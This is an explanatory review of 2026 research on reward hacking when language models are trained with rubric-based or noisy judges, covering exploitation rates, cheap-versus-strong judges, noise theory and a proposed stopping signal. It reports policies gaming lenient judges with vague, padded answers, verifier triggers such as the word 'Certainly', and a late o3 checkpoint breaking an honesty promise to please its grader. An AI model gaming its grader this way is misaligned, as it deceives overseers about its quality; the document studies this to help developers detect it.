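In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The reward was the weighted share of rubric items that the judge marked as met.

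A panel of three frontier models from different companies scored the policies' answers on the same rubrics, but had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical items and 76 percent of science items. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

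$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,U_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here $w$ is an item's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the judge credits the item at checkpoint $t$ but not at the previous one, and $U_t$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
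| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak medical judge.

The level of this rate is weak evidence of exploitation, because ordinary judging errors produce it too. If the untrained model's medical answers actually meet about 30 percent of the items, as the panel's scores suggest, the judges' published error figures imply that about 31 percent of the weak judge's credits and 15 percent of the strong judge's were wrong before training began. The strong judge's rate is therefore about what an unexploited judge would have. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation, especially since the weak judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off.

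HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides an outside check. The untrained model scored 0.214.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge | Weak judge's gain as a share of the strong judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 78% |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 88% |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 66% |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 62% |

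The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19 percent of its gain, calculated from the paper's scores (the paper reports 25 percent). It still ended well above where it started.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited items by type of error. In 36 percent of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a compound requirement. In 35 percent, it credited something the answer had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently wrote more and more of the vague, broad answers that the judge had been too lenient with from the start, rather than finding a new way to exploit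 it.

### Gaps in the rubric

A stronger judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. After a policy was trained with the strong medical judge, frontier models using the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

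About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including things such as facts, disclaimers or particular formatting. Less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers nearly tripled in length, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total.

The comparison without a rubric may exaggerate the harm. The judges' instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible but favour the untrained model's style, and no people compared the answers. Still, training with the weak judge lowered the overall ratings far more than training with the strong judge, by 2.26 points compared with 0.95 in medicine (in a version of the test with one judge).

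A judge even stronger than GPT-OSS-120B might not help much. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-120B matched medical experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did.

### The case for a cheap judge

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) screened 52 language models as judges and used 12 of them to train policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HealthBench and from PRBench, which has expert rubrics for finance and law. Three frontier models served as reference judges, both to measure the training judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers and to score the trained policies.

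Gemma 4 26B, the best of the cheap judges, agreed with the reference judges on 78 percent of items in the mixed HealthBench test, slightly less often than GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on medical items in the other study. Yet the score of the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma rose from 0.33 to 0.45, close to the 0.46 reached by the best policy trained with any judge. Across all three fields, training with Gemma produced 95 percent of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks costs about \$0.45 with Gemma and \$133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges.

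More accurate judges often did not produce better policies. In finance, six of the eight judges produced policies that scored 0.45 or 0.46, although their accuracy ranged from 81 to 91 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Mahmoud study, was 90 percent accurate in finance but produced a policy that scored only 0.38.

Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results of the policies trained with it, so a developer with a new task couldn't have known to choose it. GPT-OSS-20B, which costs even less, captured 82 percent of the available improvement overall but only 46 percent on the mixed HealthBench test. Nobody trained a policy with the expensive reference judges, so the cost comparison doesn't show whether they would have produced equally good policies.

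### Short runs and rubric scores

The two studies disagree much less when compared at similar training lengths. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench, with 120 prompts per step. The other study used about 130 prompts per step. Its weak judge tied with the strong one at step 50 and was slightly behind at step 100, and the damage it caused came after step 200. Plesner and colleagues say their results may not extend to longer training and that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

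The reference judges used the same rubrics, so their scores also can't reveal gaps in those rubrics. On PRBench, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. In some runs, nearly all answers were cut off at the limit. The longer answers may have been more useful, but in the Mahmoud study a similar growth in length raised rubric scores while answers got worse by other measures.

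The studies also test different things: one tests whether a cheap judge improves the policy at all, and the other whether the judge's reward remains a good guide throughout a long run. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy improved, but the reward stopped being a good guide before the run ended.

### Why random errors only slow learning

Run length doesn't explain why a judge that is wrong on a fifth of the items works at all. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$, the false positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability $b$, the false negative rate. Suppose also that these probabilities are the same for every wrong answer and every right answer. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

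$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

which is positive whenever the two error rates sum to less than one. A policy that is right with probability $p$ earns $a + Jp$ on average, so making it more accurate always raises its expected reward.

The same holds for a rubric. If the error rates are the same for every item, an answer with a true rubric score of $S$ earns $a + JS$ on average, which keeps all answers in the right order. If the rates differ, an item with weight $w_k$ effectively counts for $w_k J_k$, so the judge underweights the items it judges badly, which can reverse the order of two answers. Overall accuracy doesn't show which items these are, which may be one reason it predicted training results so loosely.

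*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to GRPO. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For a policy that is right half the time, the difference is 2 with a perfect judge and about 1.4 with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, so the noise slows learning but does not change its direction. In experiments that added artificial noise to the rewards for Python problems, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

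An earlier study, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), found a similar tolerance when it randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of programs. Reversing up to 20 percent of groups lowered the final score by no more than about one point, although the confidence interval at 20 percent extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used a harsher kind of noise. For a share of the training problems, they replaced the true answer with the wrong answer the model gave most often. On those problems $J$ is negative, and the error is the same every time a given problem comes up. Performance stayed close to clean training in most settings with up to 30 percent of the answers replaced. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science at 70 percent, while Llama models got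 worse at 50 percent.

Qwen tolerates many wrong answers, probably because they have little in common. Sound reasoning earns a reward on every clean problem, but no general habit produces the wrong answers that earn a reward on the others, so a policy would have to memorize them one by one. Llama seems to have done this, since its training reward on maths was almost the same at every noise level.

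Rewards that come from the policy itself are riskier. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding the policy's confidence led to collapse in every setting, and that majority voting helped only the models with extra maths training. Because the policy produces both the answer and its grade, errors in the grade can't be independent of the answer.

### Errors that a policy can find

The derivation fails when a judge accepts some wrong answers much more readily than others. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of right answers, 5 percent of ordinary wrong answers and 95 percent of wrong answers that use a certain exploit. Long training then favours the exploit, because it earns 0.95 on average and a right answer earns only 0.90. Yet if 1 percent of wrong answers use the exploit, the average false positive rate is 5.9 percent and $J$ is 0.84, which looks excellent. The measured $J$ doesn't become negative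 until about 94 percent of wrong answers use the exploit.

The condition therefore has to hold for every kind of wrong answer the policy can find, not just on average. Even that isn't enough on prompts the policy can't answer correctly, because an exploit that the judge accepts only half the time still scores higher than the policy's other wrong answers.

The judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* show that the average is not very informative. The approximate values of $J$ below are derived from their accuracy, precision and recall on the hard HealthBench tasks. The scores are for the 8-billion-parameter policy, which started at 0.16.

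| Training judge | Accuracy | Implied $J$ | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B have nearly the same $J$, but one policy's score doubled and the other's fell to half its starting level. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause of the collapse. LFM2's verdicts were barely better than guesses. The large policy still improved a little, but the smallest one ended up writing answers about one token long.

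*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) introduced such errors deliberately by training models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that was perfect except for one flaw. Random errors and consistent false negatives only delayed learning. A verifier that also accepted near misses made progress stall. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50, after which almost every answer earned the same reward.

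When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word but mostly kept its sound reasoning, and levelled off at a lower accuracy. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code with an invented output and its accuracy fell almost to zero. These outcomes depended on whether the behaviour that triggered the verifier's error interfered with solving the problem, and the initial error rate did not predict them.

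A consistent false positive doesn't always lead to exploitation, though. The standard tests for a set of short Python problems accept some wrong programs every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on these tests with training on far more thorough ones. After 400 steps, the policy trained on the thorough tests was only 0.20 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow. As with the replaced answers in the Rahman experiment, each flaw affected only one problem, so exploiting it taught the policy nothing useful for other problems. In contrast, a rubric judge that accepts vague answers does so on every prompt, so a policy that learns to be vague on one prompt can earn rewards the same way on others.

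Language-model judges seem to have this kind of general weakness. In the earlier coding study, Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked early at 0.70, then fell to 0.65 while the judge's reward rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.87, close to the 0.90 reached with real tests.

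A policy may also get better at working out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that described a conflict between what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

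| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's preferences much more strongly, whatever they were. In tests with harmless choices of coding style, this tendency also increased on average, though by different amounts across tasks. If this happens in other runs, a judge's flaws become more dangerous as training goes on, because the policy can search for them rather than find them by chance. That would be a reason to save the stronger judge for later in the run.

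### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it can't show when to switch. Rahman and colleagues suggest watching for a training reward that has levelled off while test performance stays flat, but that wouldn't have helped here because the reward kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then computes how likely it would be to write each answer with the rubric and without it:

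$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \left[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\,\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. If the policy starts learning to please the judge in other ways, those answers become less likely and the gap widens again.

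This works only if the answers written with the rubric remain good, and they did in the two weak-judge runs. In medicine, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's answers without the rubric never scored above about 0.38.

The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. The timing of the peaks is more convincing than these correlations, since any two curves that rise and then flatten tend to correlate. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, and at the same checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter medical policies with the weak judge. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the score did.

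These three policies would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score if training had stopped at the gap's peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points if it had stopped where the weak judge's reward was highest. The difference is small because performance fell slowly after the peak. Each setting had only one training run, so the timing could be less reliable elsewhere. A developer also can't recognize a peak until later checkpoints have fallen below it, which takes another 50 steps if the stopping rule requires two falls in a row.

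When the signal fires, the simplest response is to stop and keep the checkpoint from the peak. A developer with money left could continue from that checkpoint with the strong judge. Returning to the peak matters because Wolf and colleagues found that policies could not recover from earlier overoptimization even when the reward model improved. In the medical run, using the weak judge for the first 200 of 475 steps would have avoided about 42 percent of the strong judge's grading. The policy would have been only 0.01 behind on HealthBench at the switch, though nobody has tested whether it would then catch up.

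Another option is to keep the weak judge, send a random sample of answers to the strong one, and apply the correction formula from the spot-check experiment. The strong judge's verdicts would serve as the ground truth, so the policy could still exploit any errors the two judges share.

The gap can't detect a problem with the rubric, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap kept improving to the end, while judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model. To catch this, a developer could regularly ask people, or a judge without the rubric, to compare new answers with old ones. The developer could also add rubric items that penalize padding and false claims.
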